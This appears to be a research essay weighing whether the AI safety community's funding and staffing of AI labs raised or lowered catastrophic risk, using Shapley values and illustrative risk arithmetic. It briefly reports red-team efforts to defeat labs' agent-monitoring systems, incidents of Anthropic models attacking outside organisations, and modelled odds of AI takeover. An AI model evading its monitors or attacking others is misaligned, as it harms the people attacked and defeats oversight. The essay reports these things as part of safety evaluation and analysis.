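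Some of this hostility would probably exist without the investments, because these opponents also dislike effective altruism and regulation. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, but Bass still presented him as a product of the network. Giving up shares may therefore not protect a critic from the charge of self-interest. The investments did give opponents financial ties to point to, which probably persuaded some people who had no such dislike. METR still had an audience in Washington, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September, 16 days after Bass's post.

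### Critics who kept their voice

Some groups with ties to the labs have used their access to criticise them in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from automated AI research. It found that a survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that an outsider who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have caught.

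SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, has a more direct tie than METR does. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. It has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. Lab employees published their own open letter in July 2026, so working for a lab does not keep everyone quiet either.

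These examples show that ties don't make criticism impossible, but they are little help in estimating how much criticism was withheld, since they don't include critics who stayed silent. Ties may also affect some kinds of criticism more than others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up one METR review as questioning the method of Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. That conclusion may be correct, but we would also expect such a review from an evaluator that feels free to correct a company's reasoning and is reluctant to say that the company should stop.

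### Measuring lost independence

One could look for bias by asking tied and untied groups to judge the same releases. A simple comparison would mislead, because one group may be harsher about every lab. The fix is to include a lab to which neither group has ties:

*effect of the tie = (tied score for lab A − tied score for lab B) − (untied score for lab A − untied score for lab B)*

Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that groups with ties to Anthropic give it 7 and another lab 5, while groups without ties give them 6 and 5. The ties then appear to add (7 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 1 point in Anthropic's favour.

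That point might reflect knowledge rather than bias, because people close to a lab may have seen good practices that others have not. Giving both groups the same documents would remove part of this problem. Deleting the companies' names would also help, although experts might still recognise the models.

The existing ratings are a poor substitute. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both place Anthropic first, but Tallinn funds SaferAI and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the two ratings aren't fully independent. The UK AI Security Institute would be a better comparison for financial independence because taxpayers fund it, though it too depends on labs for access.

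METR's *Updates* describes two similar tests, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In the second, published in October, one METR and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities. If the supposed tie to Anthropic mattered, METR might have described similar flaws more gently in March than in October. Independent security experts could check by grading the severity of each flaw from the technical details alone, then comparing their grades with METR's wording.

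Incidents are another test, because a lab and an outsider both have to explain the same event. Anthropic told Congress that its models' attacks on outside organisations were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back that statement. METR agreed in September to investigate those incidents for eight weeks, so METR's explanation can be compared with Anthropic's.

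Evaluators could also record, before a lab sees the draft, what they want to publish. METR has stated that Anthropic made no redactions, but a full record would list every change a lab requested and whether the evaluator accepted it. An independent body could hold the original drafts and release them after a few years, once the commercial secrets had lost their value. These records would still miss criticism that reviewers decided not to write down, which only a comparison with groups without ties to the labs could reveal.

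## Dividing credit and blame among many contributors

Tallinn and Moskovitz could each be right that his own money made little difference, even if the community's donors together made a large one. Dividing the credit and blame among the donors therefore takes more than asking what would have happened if any one of them had not given.

### But-for credit

But-for credit is the difference one contributor made, holding all the other contributors fixed:

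*but-for credit = value of the outcome with the contributor − value of the outcome without*

But-for credit gives each person credit for everything that would not have happened without them, so when several people were all necessary, it counts the same result more than once. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors with $1,000 each. They can share a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If they share, each gets credit for all 15 units, which adds up to 30. But-for credit would also lead them to the wrong choice, because each donor would get more credit for sharing, although the separate projects would do 20 units of good in total.

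When contributors could have replaced one another, their but-for credits add up to less than their combined effect. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2 and release it to the public. The first release does 10 million units of harm and the others add none. If any one of the ten had held back, the others would still have caused the harm, so but-for credit assigns no blame to any of them.

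The backers of a popular new lab are in a similar position. Suppose a lab needs its founders and any one of *n* willing funders. If *n* is 2 or more, the lab would survive the loss of any single funder, so each funder gets no but-for credit, while the founders get credit for the whole lab. Ten funders could each truthfully report that they made no difference, and adding up their reports would wrongly suggest that the lab needed no funding.

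But-for credit is still the right measure for a donor when the other donors have already decided. It is also the right measure for the community as a whole, because the net effect of its support is the difference between the world with all of that support and the world with none. Adding up each contributor's but-for credit is the wrong way to estimate that difference.

### The Shapley value

A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the total when they join, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

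The founders of a lab, F, and two willing funders, A and B, can join in six orders. The lab exists as soon as F and at least one funder have joined, and whoever joins at that moment gets the credit for that order.

| Order of joining | Who completes the lab |
|---|---|
| F, A, B | A |
| F, B, A | B |
| A, F, B | F |
| B, F, A | F |
| A, B, F | F |
| B, A, F | F |

The founders complete the lab in four of the six possible orders of joining, so their share is 2/3. Each funder completes it in one order, so each gets 1/6.

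The same reasoning works for any number of funders. With *n* funders there are *n* + 1 parties, and the founders complete the lab unless they come first, which happens in one order out of every *n* + 1. Their share is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1). A funder completes the lab only by coming second, straight after the founders. The chance of that is 1/(*n* + 1) × 1/*n*, so

*each funder's share = 1/(n(n + 1))*

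*all funders' joint share = n × 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/(n + 1)*

| Willing funders | Founders' share | Each funder's share | Funders' joint share | Each funder's but-for credit | Effect if all funders refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | No lab |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0 | No lab |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3% | 25% | 0 | No lab |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0 | No lab |

The Shapley value divides credit or blame into shares that always add up to 100 per cent. Interchangeable funders get equal shares, and anyone who never changes the outcome gets nothing. If a venture has two separate parts, a contributor's shares of the parts add up to their share of the whole. Sempere argues for the Shapley value on the grounds that no other rule has all four properties. In his GPT-2 example, each of the ten people gets a tenth of the blame.

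His post also presents this game as a charity that needs to hire any one of several applicants. He gets 66.66 per cent for the charity with two applicants and 75 per cent with three, matching the table. His figures for seven applicants, 85.71 per cent for the charity and 2.38 per cent for each applicant, are those for six. With seven, the shares are 87.5 and 1.8 per cent. He also guessed that the charity's share is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which contradicts his own results for two and three applicants.

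The last column of the table matters most for judging the community's support. Suppose a lab with ten willing funders adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The funders' joint share of the blame is 0.18 points, but if all ten had refused, the lab would not have existed to add the full two points. So a small share of the blame is poor evidence that a joint refusal would have achieved little.

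#### Who counts as a contributor

If the ten funders act as one body, the calculation has two parties, the founders and the funders, and each gets half. The funders' joint share rises from 9 per cent to 50 per cent, although the lab, its money and its effects are the same. Sempere shows that the grouping of contributors also matters in the case of a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that all had to cooperate.

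Supporters of a lab could shrink their share of the credit or blame by counting other contributors separately. Anthropic had seven founders. Suppose the company needed all seven and either of two funders. If the founders count as one contributor, the funders' joint share is a third. If the founders count separately, the funders get credit only in the orders where all seven founders come before both funders. That happens in one in 36 orders, so the funders' joint share falls to under 3 per cent. An assessor has to settle the list of contributors before calculating anything, and should show how the result changes under a different list.

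Outside investors cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the two funders belong to the safety community and a venture firm would also have funded the lab. Counting the firm as a third funder gives the community's two funders a joint share of one sixth. Leaving it out gives them one third. Treating the firm's money as available whatever anyone else does gives them no share, because the founders could have started the lab without them.

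Readers of Sempere's post discussed whether to leave people with different aims out of the calculation. In one example, a bus falls off a cliff, and Superman catches it and carries it to its destination. The Shapley value gives the driver half the credit for the passengers' safe arrival, which seems absurd. One suggested remedy was to count only people with broadly similar goals. But an indifferent investor's money would have paid for the same chips, so leaving that investor out can make a lab look more dependent on the community than it was. For Anthropic, the right treatment depends on whether venture firms would have funded the company from the start, which is disputed. Tallinn believes they would have, but Newcomer reported that they passed on it for years.

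#### Replies to Sempere

The philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on Derek Parfit, objected that following the Shapley value can lead to bad decisions. In Sempere's example of the two donors, suppose the first has already paid $1,000 towards the shared project. The second donor can complete it and produce 15 units of good, or fund a separate project that produces 10. The Shapley value credits the second donor with only half of the 15 units, or 7.5, so a donor who naively maximises it picks the separate project. That wastes the first donor's money and produces 5 fewer units of good. Ord suggested treating payments already made as part of the background, which gives the second donor credit for all 15 units. Another reader replied that this was simply the correct way to apply the Shapley value.

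Sharing credit equally can also mislead donors when someone else would almost certainly fund the same work. A donor can give $5,000 to a programme that saves three lives and has a 99.9 per cent chance of being funded by somebody else, or to one that saves a single life and has no other donor. Equal sharing credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first programme and 1 for the second, yet the second gift does far more good. If many other funders really were eager to back a lab, a worried donor would have done better to fund something that nobody else wanted to support.

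Defenders of the Shapley value answer that large donors rarely face decisions that are already settled, because they give every year and other donors adjust to them. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about cooperation, but accepts that most of the world either is not allied with effective altruism or cooperates with it only implicitly. This limits how far the argument applies to the labs, because Tallinn and Moskovitz might have agreed on a common plan, but Eric Schmidt had no reason to join it.

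The Shapley value is suited to dividing a known total among people who worked together, such as several donors reporting the same success. It cannot determine the total, and it is a poor way to decide on the next gift unless the donor first works out which other decisions have not yet been made.

### Judging a shared policy

When Tallinn conceded that his critics had a fair point, he was judging investment in the labs as a policy shared by similar people instead of as his own act. Under that view, each funder in the example of the lab with two willing funders has to consider what would happen if both refused, so neither can justify investing by saying the other would have funded the lab anyway.

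Under this standard, such funders also get more credit. If Tallinn is responsible for all the AI development that like-minded investors paid for, he can also take credit for all the safety work that their returns pay for. He cannot take credit for his own grants while blaming other investors for speeding up AI development.

Dai objected that people's decisions are rarely linked closely enough for this. He suspects that, under functional decision theory, the group whose choices move with one's own would be tiny, "basically just copies of oneself". One commenter replied that similarity comes in degrees, so partly similar people should count in part. Another argued that the theory could influence only people who also believe in it. If an investor declines purely because of functional decision theory, that decision is no evidence of what investors who have never heard of it will do.

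Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the disagreement. Suppose *n* like-minded investors are a lab's only possible funders, and one investor's refusal gives each of the others a chance *q* of refusing too. If the others decide separately, the refusal stops the lab with probability

*P = qⁿ⁻¹*

If each of the other investors independently has a 30 per cent chance (*q*) of joining the first investor's refusal, the probability that all of them refuse is 30 per cent with two investors in total but under 3 per cent with four. Dai would put *q* close to zero, and Tallinn's argument is strongest if *q* is close to one. If the other investors all follow one adviser, however, they refuse or accept together. If they then have a 30 per cent chance of joining the refusal as a group, the probability stays at 30 per cent however many investors there are.

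The early investors had links of this ordinary kind. Tallinn discussed Anthropic with Yudkowsky and a colleague before he invested, and Remmelt Ellen writes that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Such an adviser could have swayed several funders at once, whether or not any theory of correlated choice is right. A private refusal influences nobody. Tallinn seems to have learned of Dai's decision from a comment Dai posted years after the first funding round, too late to affect Tallinn's own decision.

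Judging the policy therefore suits some contributors better than others. 80,000 Hours advised thousands of people about working at labs, so its advice was a policy, and its effect was the combined effect on everyone who followed it. An engineer who took a job at OpenAI is more fairly judged by comparison with the runner-up for that job, unless the engineer's example drew in others.

### How wide to draw the account

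When a group shares a policy, the credit or blame it receives depends on how much of its activity one counts. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's charge that the community had helped to found all three labs. Cowen called the influence "truly remarkable", congratulated the movements on it, and said he would give Habryka's comments "a different valence". The two could thus agree on what the community caused and disagree about whether it deserved credit or blame.

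*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a LessWrong post by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, drew a comment in 2026 about whether to count the labs themselves. Capacity-building means bringing more people into a field, for example through university groups, fellowships and career advice. The commenter wrote that, loosely construed, it also led to the founding of the three labs. If one counts the labs, the commenter added, capacity-building has probably been strongly harmful so far, though it was "not clear that you should" count them.

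One reply was that anyone who assigns blame that broadly must also credit the work with the broader movement concerned about catastrophic risk. On this view, without that movement the world would face the same dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare. Habryka similarly argued that the community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and is one of the few places people turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought this possibly outweighed the harm from the labs' acceleration. But he also found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect had been strongly harmful, so counting benefits as broadly as harms did not settle the question for him.

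Credit and blame should meet the same test of causation. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter doubted that the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, because companies have commercial reasons to study their own models. A similar doubt applies to public concern about AI, since ChatGPT would have alarmed many people even if nobody had written about AI risk before 2022. A critic who accepts a chain of introductions and essays as proof that the community caused OpenAI's founding should accept similar evidence that it caused public concern, and a defender who demands strict proof for the labs should demand it for the concern too.

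The wider movement's benefits, however large, justify supporting the labs only if they depended on that support. Yudkowsky could have written his essays without introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Open Philanthropy could have paid for research on AI risk without paying OpenAI. Defenders need to show that some of the benefit would not have happened without the support. One example may be the attention people give the head of a lab who says that AI could cause extinction. A defender of the labs told a campaigner that such statements had made campaigning far easier. But that benefit counts only to the extent that the heads of other labs would not have made similar statements.

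Habryka mainly objected to lumping all capacity-building together. He thinks some of it was predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad, and that much of it undermines what other capacity-building has achieved. He offered a rough way to tell them apart, though he denied that any short test would be enough. The harmful kind mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building stronger AI or gaining personal power, while the good kind puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By this rough standard, advising engineers to join a lab would often count as harmful, whatever the engineers intended. A donor would learn little about which kind to fund from an average over both.

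The exchange also included an attempt to measure where trainees end up. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, could in principle supply staff to the labs' capabilities teams, which make models more powerful. A commenter imagined a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. A programme that added 500 to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS's own career data showed about eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. These figures are encouraging only if the job titles describe the work accurately. Feedback training would once have been classed as safety work, and another commenter objected that some alignment work mainly helps to make stronger systems.

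### Counting the same credit twice

The more contributors an account includes, the more chances it has to count one success several times. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, asked people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 respondents, 25 per cent named university groups, the most common answer, and 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, the second most common. The published list contains 426 mentions, excluding sub-entries. If each influence were credited with the career of everyone who named it, the total would be 426 careers for 329 people.

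Sixty per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the same survey as evidence that the field would have grown much less without such projects. Both uses are fair, but treating them as two successes counts the same careers twice. The survey may also overstate the programmes' influence. Coefficient Giving ran it, found some respondents through field-building groups, and acknowledges that respondents may have had its grantees in mind when they answered.

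Several contributors can claim credit for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also stresses the personal grants that let him work on safety, encouragement from mentors, and starting capital from donors. If Apollo needed all four of Hobbhahn, the grants, MATS and the starting capital, each has a but-for credit of 100 per cent, for a total of 400 per cent. The Shapley value gives each of them 25 per cent. But if Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, claims MATS's 25 per cent while MATS also claims it, the total rises to 125 per cent.

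The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Shapley values*, recommends using these values as adjustment factors to prevent double counting. Double counting can occur because each party's claim about its counterfactual impact ignores what would happen if the others did not cooperate. For the labs, the adjustment has to cover blame as well as credit. An assessor might blame ChatGPT's early release in full on Open Philanthropy's grant, on the hiring of safety-minded staff and on the work on feedback training, and so count the same few weeks of acceleration three times.

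Some people's work could also be counted more than once. Neel Nanda, a senior interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, credits his university's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours, and his mentor at Anthropic, Chris Olah, with helping him. His research could be counted as a success for the AI safety community, as a benefit of safety staff at Anthropic, and as a benefit of safety staff at DeepMind. Counting the research once and dividing the credit avoids this, as long as Nanda himself and anyone outside the community who helped also get a share.

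## A worked account with numbers

However an assessor divides the credit and blame, there has to be a total to divide. Estimating it is easier if every entry is in the same unit, percentage points of catastrophic risk. Costs of the support then count as positive numbers and benefits as negative ones:

*net change in risk = kT + c − q − w*

Here T is the acceleration in months, k is the risk added by each month of lost preparation, and c is the risk added by the supporters' loss of independence. The reduction in risk from safer conduct inside the labs is q, and the reduction from investment returns spent on safety work is w.

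The break-even acceleration is the value of T at which the costs and benefits cancel:

*break-even T = (q + w − c) ÷ k*

Nobody has measured these quantities on this scale, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose safer conduct lowered the risk by 0.5 points, spending on safety lowered it by 0.2, and lost independence raised it by 0.2. Without any acceleration, the support would have lowered the risk by 0.5 points. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points, the support raised the risk overall only if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than 5 months. That threshold falls to about 1.7 months if each month adds 0.3 points, and rises to 25 months if each month adds 0.02.

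| Acceleration (T) | Net change if k = 0.02 | Net change if k = 0.1 | Net change if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.48 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 months | −0.42 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| 6 months | −0.38 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 18 months | −0.14 | +1.3 | +4.9 |
| 36 months | +0.22 | +3.1 | +10.3 |

The first two rows are close to the upper ends of Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's effect, from the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. With Christiano's 4 weeks, the support lowered the risk at all three values of k. With Habryka's 16 weeks, whether it lowered the risk depends on k. At 18 months, the longest speedup that the evidence on GPT-3 easily supports, the support lowered the risk only if a month of preparation was worth very little.

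Disagreements about c, q and w generally change the sign of the result only near the break-even point. With four months of acceleration at 0.1 points each, the support lowered the risk by 0.1 points. If none of the money from Anthropic's shares buys useful safety work in time, w is zero and the support raised the risk by 0.1 points. Doubling c, the risk added by lost independence, has the same effect. Neither change would alter the sign at one month or at 18. The exception is if c is larger than q and w together, in which case the support raised the risk even if it caused no acceleration.

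Replaceability can change the sign of the total only if it affects the harms and benefits differently. If other people would have supplied half of everything the community did for the labs, good and bad, every entry would halve and so would the total. Defenders therefore have to argue that other backers would have paid for the same chips but cared less about safety, which reduces T but not q. In the case of 18 months at 0.1 points each, the support lowers risk overall only if those backers would have caused at least 13 of the 18 months anyway. A critic can argue instead that customers and regulators would have forced most of the safer conduct, which reduces q but not T.

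### The argument over the OpenAI grant

In July 2023, two people tried a small version of this calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum. Remmelt Ellen's post *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) asked what would have happened without the money. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the grant to OpenAI was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, judged by the difference it made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to put more emphasis on alignment.

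A user called NickLaing objected that Greenblatt had ignored acceleration, and that even a 0.001 per cent contribution to speeding up the race could make the grant strongly net negative. Greenblatt thought it would be "an amazingly good trade" if the grant made the race 0.001 per cent faster but OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, though he added that the real speedup was probably "way, way more than 0.001%". NickLaing's instinct was that a 0.1 per cent speedup would do more harm than the extra focus did good, although a decent counterargument might reverse that view.

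If dangerous AI was ten years away, 0.001 per cent of the wait is about 53 minutes and 0.1 per cent is about 3.7 days. The two positions are compatible, because somebody who thought the extra focus was worth one day of delay would accept Greenblatt's trade and reject NickLaing's. At 0.1 points a month, 3.7 days would add only about 0.012 points of risk.

The larger disagreement is about whether the speedup was days, months or years. Greenblatt guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and said this was more than most people he talked to believed. That is roughly 50 to 300 times NickLaing's 3.7 days. Greenblatt thought the grant money itself had a relatively tiny effect and was not why most of those people worked there. NickLaing replied that if Greenblatt's estimate for the staff was close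 to right, the grant looked even worse.

That depends on how many of those people the grant attracted. Greenblatt named the implied endorsement, which might have drawn effective altruists to OpenAI, as the grant's main possible harm. If the grant was responsible for a hundredth of the staff's effect, it sped up AI by 2 to 11 days. If it was responsible for a tenth, it sped up AI by 18 days to 3.6 months. At 0.1 points a month, the first range adds almost no risk, while the second adds up to 0.36 points, enough to cancel most of the illustrative gain from safer conduct at all the labs.

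The staff were part of the community's support, so an account of that support has to include their full effect. At 0.1 points a month, six months to three years of acceleration adds 0.6 to 3.6 points of risk. Greenblatt thought that having these people at OpenAI was probably good on balance because of their influence and safety work, though he did not think their capabilities work was good on its own. For the balance to be good, either they must have lowered the risk by more than 0.6 points in other ways, or a month of preparation must be worth less than 0.1 points. He didn't give a figure for either.

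The meaning of "5 per cent more focused" is also unclear. One reader thought the grant had already proved worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by 2023, spread over four years, while the computing power used for training was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If OpenAI's own supply grew at that rate, it would be about 311 times larger after four years, and the promised amount would be only 0.06 per cent of it.

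Even a real change in focus counts only if it lowers the risk. Suppose that OpenAI's models account for 4 percentage points of catastrophic risk and that 5 per cent more focus removes a fortieth of that, or 0.1 points. With k at 0.1 points per month, this would offset the risk added by one month of acceleration. The reduction would be about eight times the risk added by a 3.7-day speedup, but only a sixth of the risk added by a six-month one.

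### What a month of delay is worth

Few people have published figures that can be used to calculate k, and none of the figures below is specific to the years when the community backed the labs. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates that each extra year of alignment research might cut the existential risk from AI by about 1 per cent. That is about 0.08 points a month, close to the middle value in the illustration.

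*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives much higher figures in a worked example. The example assumes an 18-month takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent. Rules that limit the risk each company may take reduce it to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China, which the group thinks would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If the whole 35-point reduction came from a 12-month delay, each month would lower the risk by about 2.9 percentage points.

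The group says that it is highly uncertain and chose the numbers as an example. Extra time would account for only part of the reduction. The proposed rules would also give a company that caught its model misbehaving a reason to withdraw it, which would lower the risk however fast AI develops.

The economist Li Gan has turned the example into a model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works with cumulative hazard, the sum of the month-by-month rates at which a catastrophe could strike. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the model, each month of safety research lowers every later danger, but the lab's existing systems remain dangerous while it waits. A month's pause in development is therefore worth

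*value of a month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still*

At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Multiplying a small change in hazard by the chance of escaping catastrophe, here 25 per cent, gives the change in probability. The result is 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates a similar quantity for a lab that slows its research slightly throughout takeoff instead of pausing. Each extra month then lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083, or about 2.1 points.

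| Basis for k | Points per month | Break-even acceleration with the other figures unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | 0.08 | 6 months |
| AI Futures Project, if the whole gain came from a year's delay | 2.9 | 5 days |
| Gan, a pause at the start of takeoff | 2.9 | 5 days |
| Gan, slightly slower research throughout takeoff | 2.1 | 7 days |

The last three rows are not independent. Gan took the 75 and 40 per cent risks from the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from one to the other, which is why the rows match at 2.9. Gan calls the numbers a scenario and notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent, the same method would give about 0.8 points a month at the start of takeoff.

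Combining these values of k with the illustrative gain of 0.5 points from safer conduct would also be a mistake, because 0.5 points is less than a hundredth of the danger in a world with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Somebody who thinks safety-minded staff removed a twentieth of that danger should enter 3.75 points, which raises the break-even from 5 days to 1.3 months. Taking k from a pessimist and q from an optimist makes almost any acceleration look disastrous.

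### Early months and late months

The formula uses a single k, although a month in 2020 and a month of takeoff may have very different values. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in takeoff is much more valuable, because going too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar view for many of the cases he models. He favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His calculation isn't directly comparable with this one, since it weighs the interests of people alive today and counts deaths from disease and ageing as a harm of waiting.

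Gan's basic model gives the opposite order. A month's pause is worth most at the start of takeoff, and its value becomes negative after 15.9 of the 18 months. By then the current model is already dangerous, so using it for another month adds more hazard than a month's research can remove from the short time left. But Gan assumes here that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings stay useful. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to month 9.2.

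Most of the support came years before any such takeoff, so if late months matter most, the months lost because of it mattered less. If a month in 2020 was worth a thirtieth of Gan's first month of takeoff, k would be about 0.1. If it was worth a tenth, k would be about 0.3. The right fraction depends largely on how much useful safety research was possible before strong models existed, and Christiano's expectations about this turned out to be badly wrong.

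Support for a new lab may also have shortened takeoff. In the model of the race, Gan finds that three competing labs pass through takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch it to 69. Adding a lab makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given research effort stays the same. Helping to found Anthropic could therefore have shortened both the period before takeoff and takeoff itself. Suppose the support removed four months before takeoff, worth 0.05 points each, and half a month of takeoff, worth 2 points a month. The first loss adds 0.2 points of risk and the second adds 1. In this example, an assessor who looked only at how much earlier GPT-3 or ChatGPT appeared would miss most of the added risk.

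k could also be negative for the early months if weak chatbots gave the world a warning it used, or if an earlier start prevented a more sudden jump later. With k at −0.05, six months of acceleration would lower the risk by 0.3 points, and the total effect of the support would be a reduction of 0.8. The AI company Conjecture opposes relying on this kind of argument. Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that the costs of pushing capabilities are much higher than they may appear, and that a merely plausible case for doing so is not enough.

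Another argument for a negative k is that powerful AI could protect people from other disasters, so getting it sooner would shorten their exposure. *Differential technological development* reports a simple model, based on a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which faster AI could easily reduce the total risk. Other reasonable values for a few inputs that are very hard to estimate could reverse the result. The argument depends on the dangers of developing other new technologies, because background dangers that build up steadily with time add little risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that these background dangers, excluding AI, add about 0.003 per cent a year in total. The definition of catastrophic risk used here covers only disasters caused by AI, so an assessor who accepts the argument needs an extra entry for other disasters.

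### Entries that affect one another

The same decision often changes several entries at once, which simply adding them ignores. Faster progress leaves safety staff less time to develop their methods and makes AI shares more valuable. Suppose each month of acceleration removes 0.02 points from the gain from safer conduct and adds 0.03 to the gain from investment returns. With k at 0.1, the effect on conduct alone lowers the break-even from 5 months to 4.2, the effect on returns alone raises it to 7.1, and both together raise it to 5.6.

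The adjustment for returns should be smaller when AI advances very quickly, because donors may not be able to spend the money in time. Lost independence can also reduce the benefit of safer conduct, since a lab is more likely to keep a burdensome precaution if outsiders would complain about its removal. An assessor who has already reduced q for that reason should not count the loss of complaints again in c.

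Some of the same people contributed to both the acceleration and the safer conduct. Amodei worked on both feedback training and GPT-3. A critic who removes the harm of his GPT-3 work from the calculation can't assume that his safety work would have happened in the same form. That depends on what he would have done instead, which the single formula leaves out.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

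*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Bates wrote for a contest on AI risk, argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs to a chain of probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to show the whole range of results. Uncertainty about k and T makes the average misleading in this account too, because the two are multiplied.

Suppose the other illustrative figures stay the same, but k is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3, and the acceleration is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 12 months. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations. The support lowered the risk in six of them, and the median result is a reduction of 0.2 points. But the average is an increase of 0.29 points, because the worst case, 12 months at 0.3 points each, adds a net 3.1 points.

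So somebody with these beliefs should think both that the support probably lowered the risk and that on average it raised it. The average is the figure to use for the overall chance of catastrophe, since a large increase in a few cases counts as much as small reductions in many. But it depends heavily on the worst of the nine combinations. Without that one, the other eight average a reduction of about 0.06 points. People who agree about those eight could therefore still disagree about whether the support was harmful, depending on how likely they think the worst one is.

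## What supporters now say, and what it proves

Only the supporters know some of what is needed to judge whether their support raised or lowered risk overall, such as why they gave and how much a lab listened to them afterwards. Several have since spoken about their choices, and critics quote the gloomier remarks as confessions. But a supporter may regret that a strategy failed, or that the outcome looks frightening, without wanting to reverse the decision. Such a supporter may still be right that refusing to give would have left the world in more danger.

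### Statements of regret

Tallinn said "Plan A failed" in an interview Semafor published on 28 April 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and the labs he had backed had just declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He complained of a "dissonance" in which people at the labs worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address their worries. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark answered that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

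Tallinn regretted his strategy of trying to steer the labs by owning part of them, because the refusals showed him how little his shares could do. He did not say that his money had made AI arrive sooner, or that an indifferent investor in his place would have done less harm. He called it "great" to have a lab focused on safety, but he also described founding another competitor as proliferation. His new plan was for governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

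Three years later he still claimed little influence. In late April 2026 he told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that he did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do. He admired Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, and called it the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. But he had played no direct part in the decision. Anthropic's board had grown, so each investor had less of a voice, and he lived too far away to keep up with fast-moving events.

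He also told Hsu that "sign uncertainties are everywhere" because much of the safety community's technical research had helped make AI more capable. This goes further than his 2023 remark, since it concerns harm, not just a lack of influence. But he was talking about the research, which the community could have funded without buying shares in any lab.

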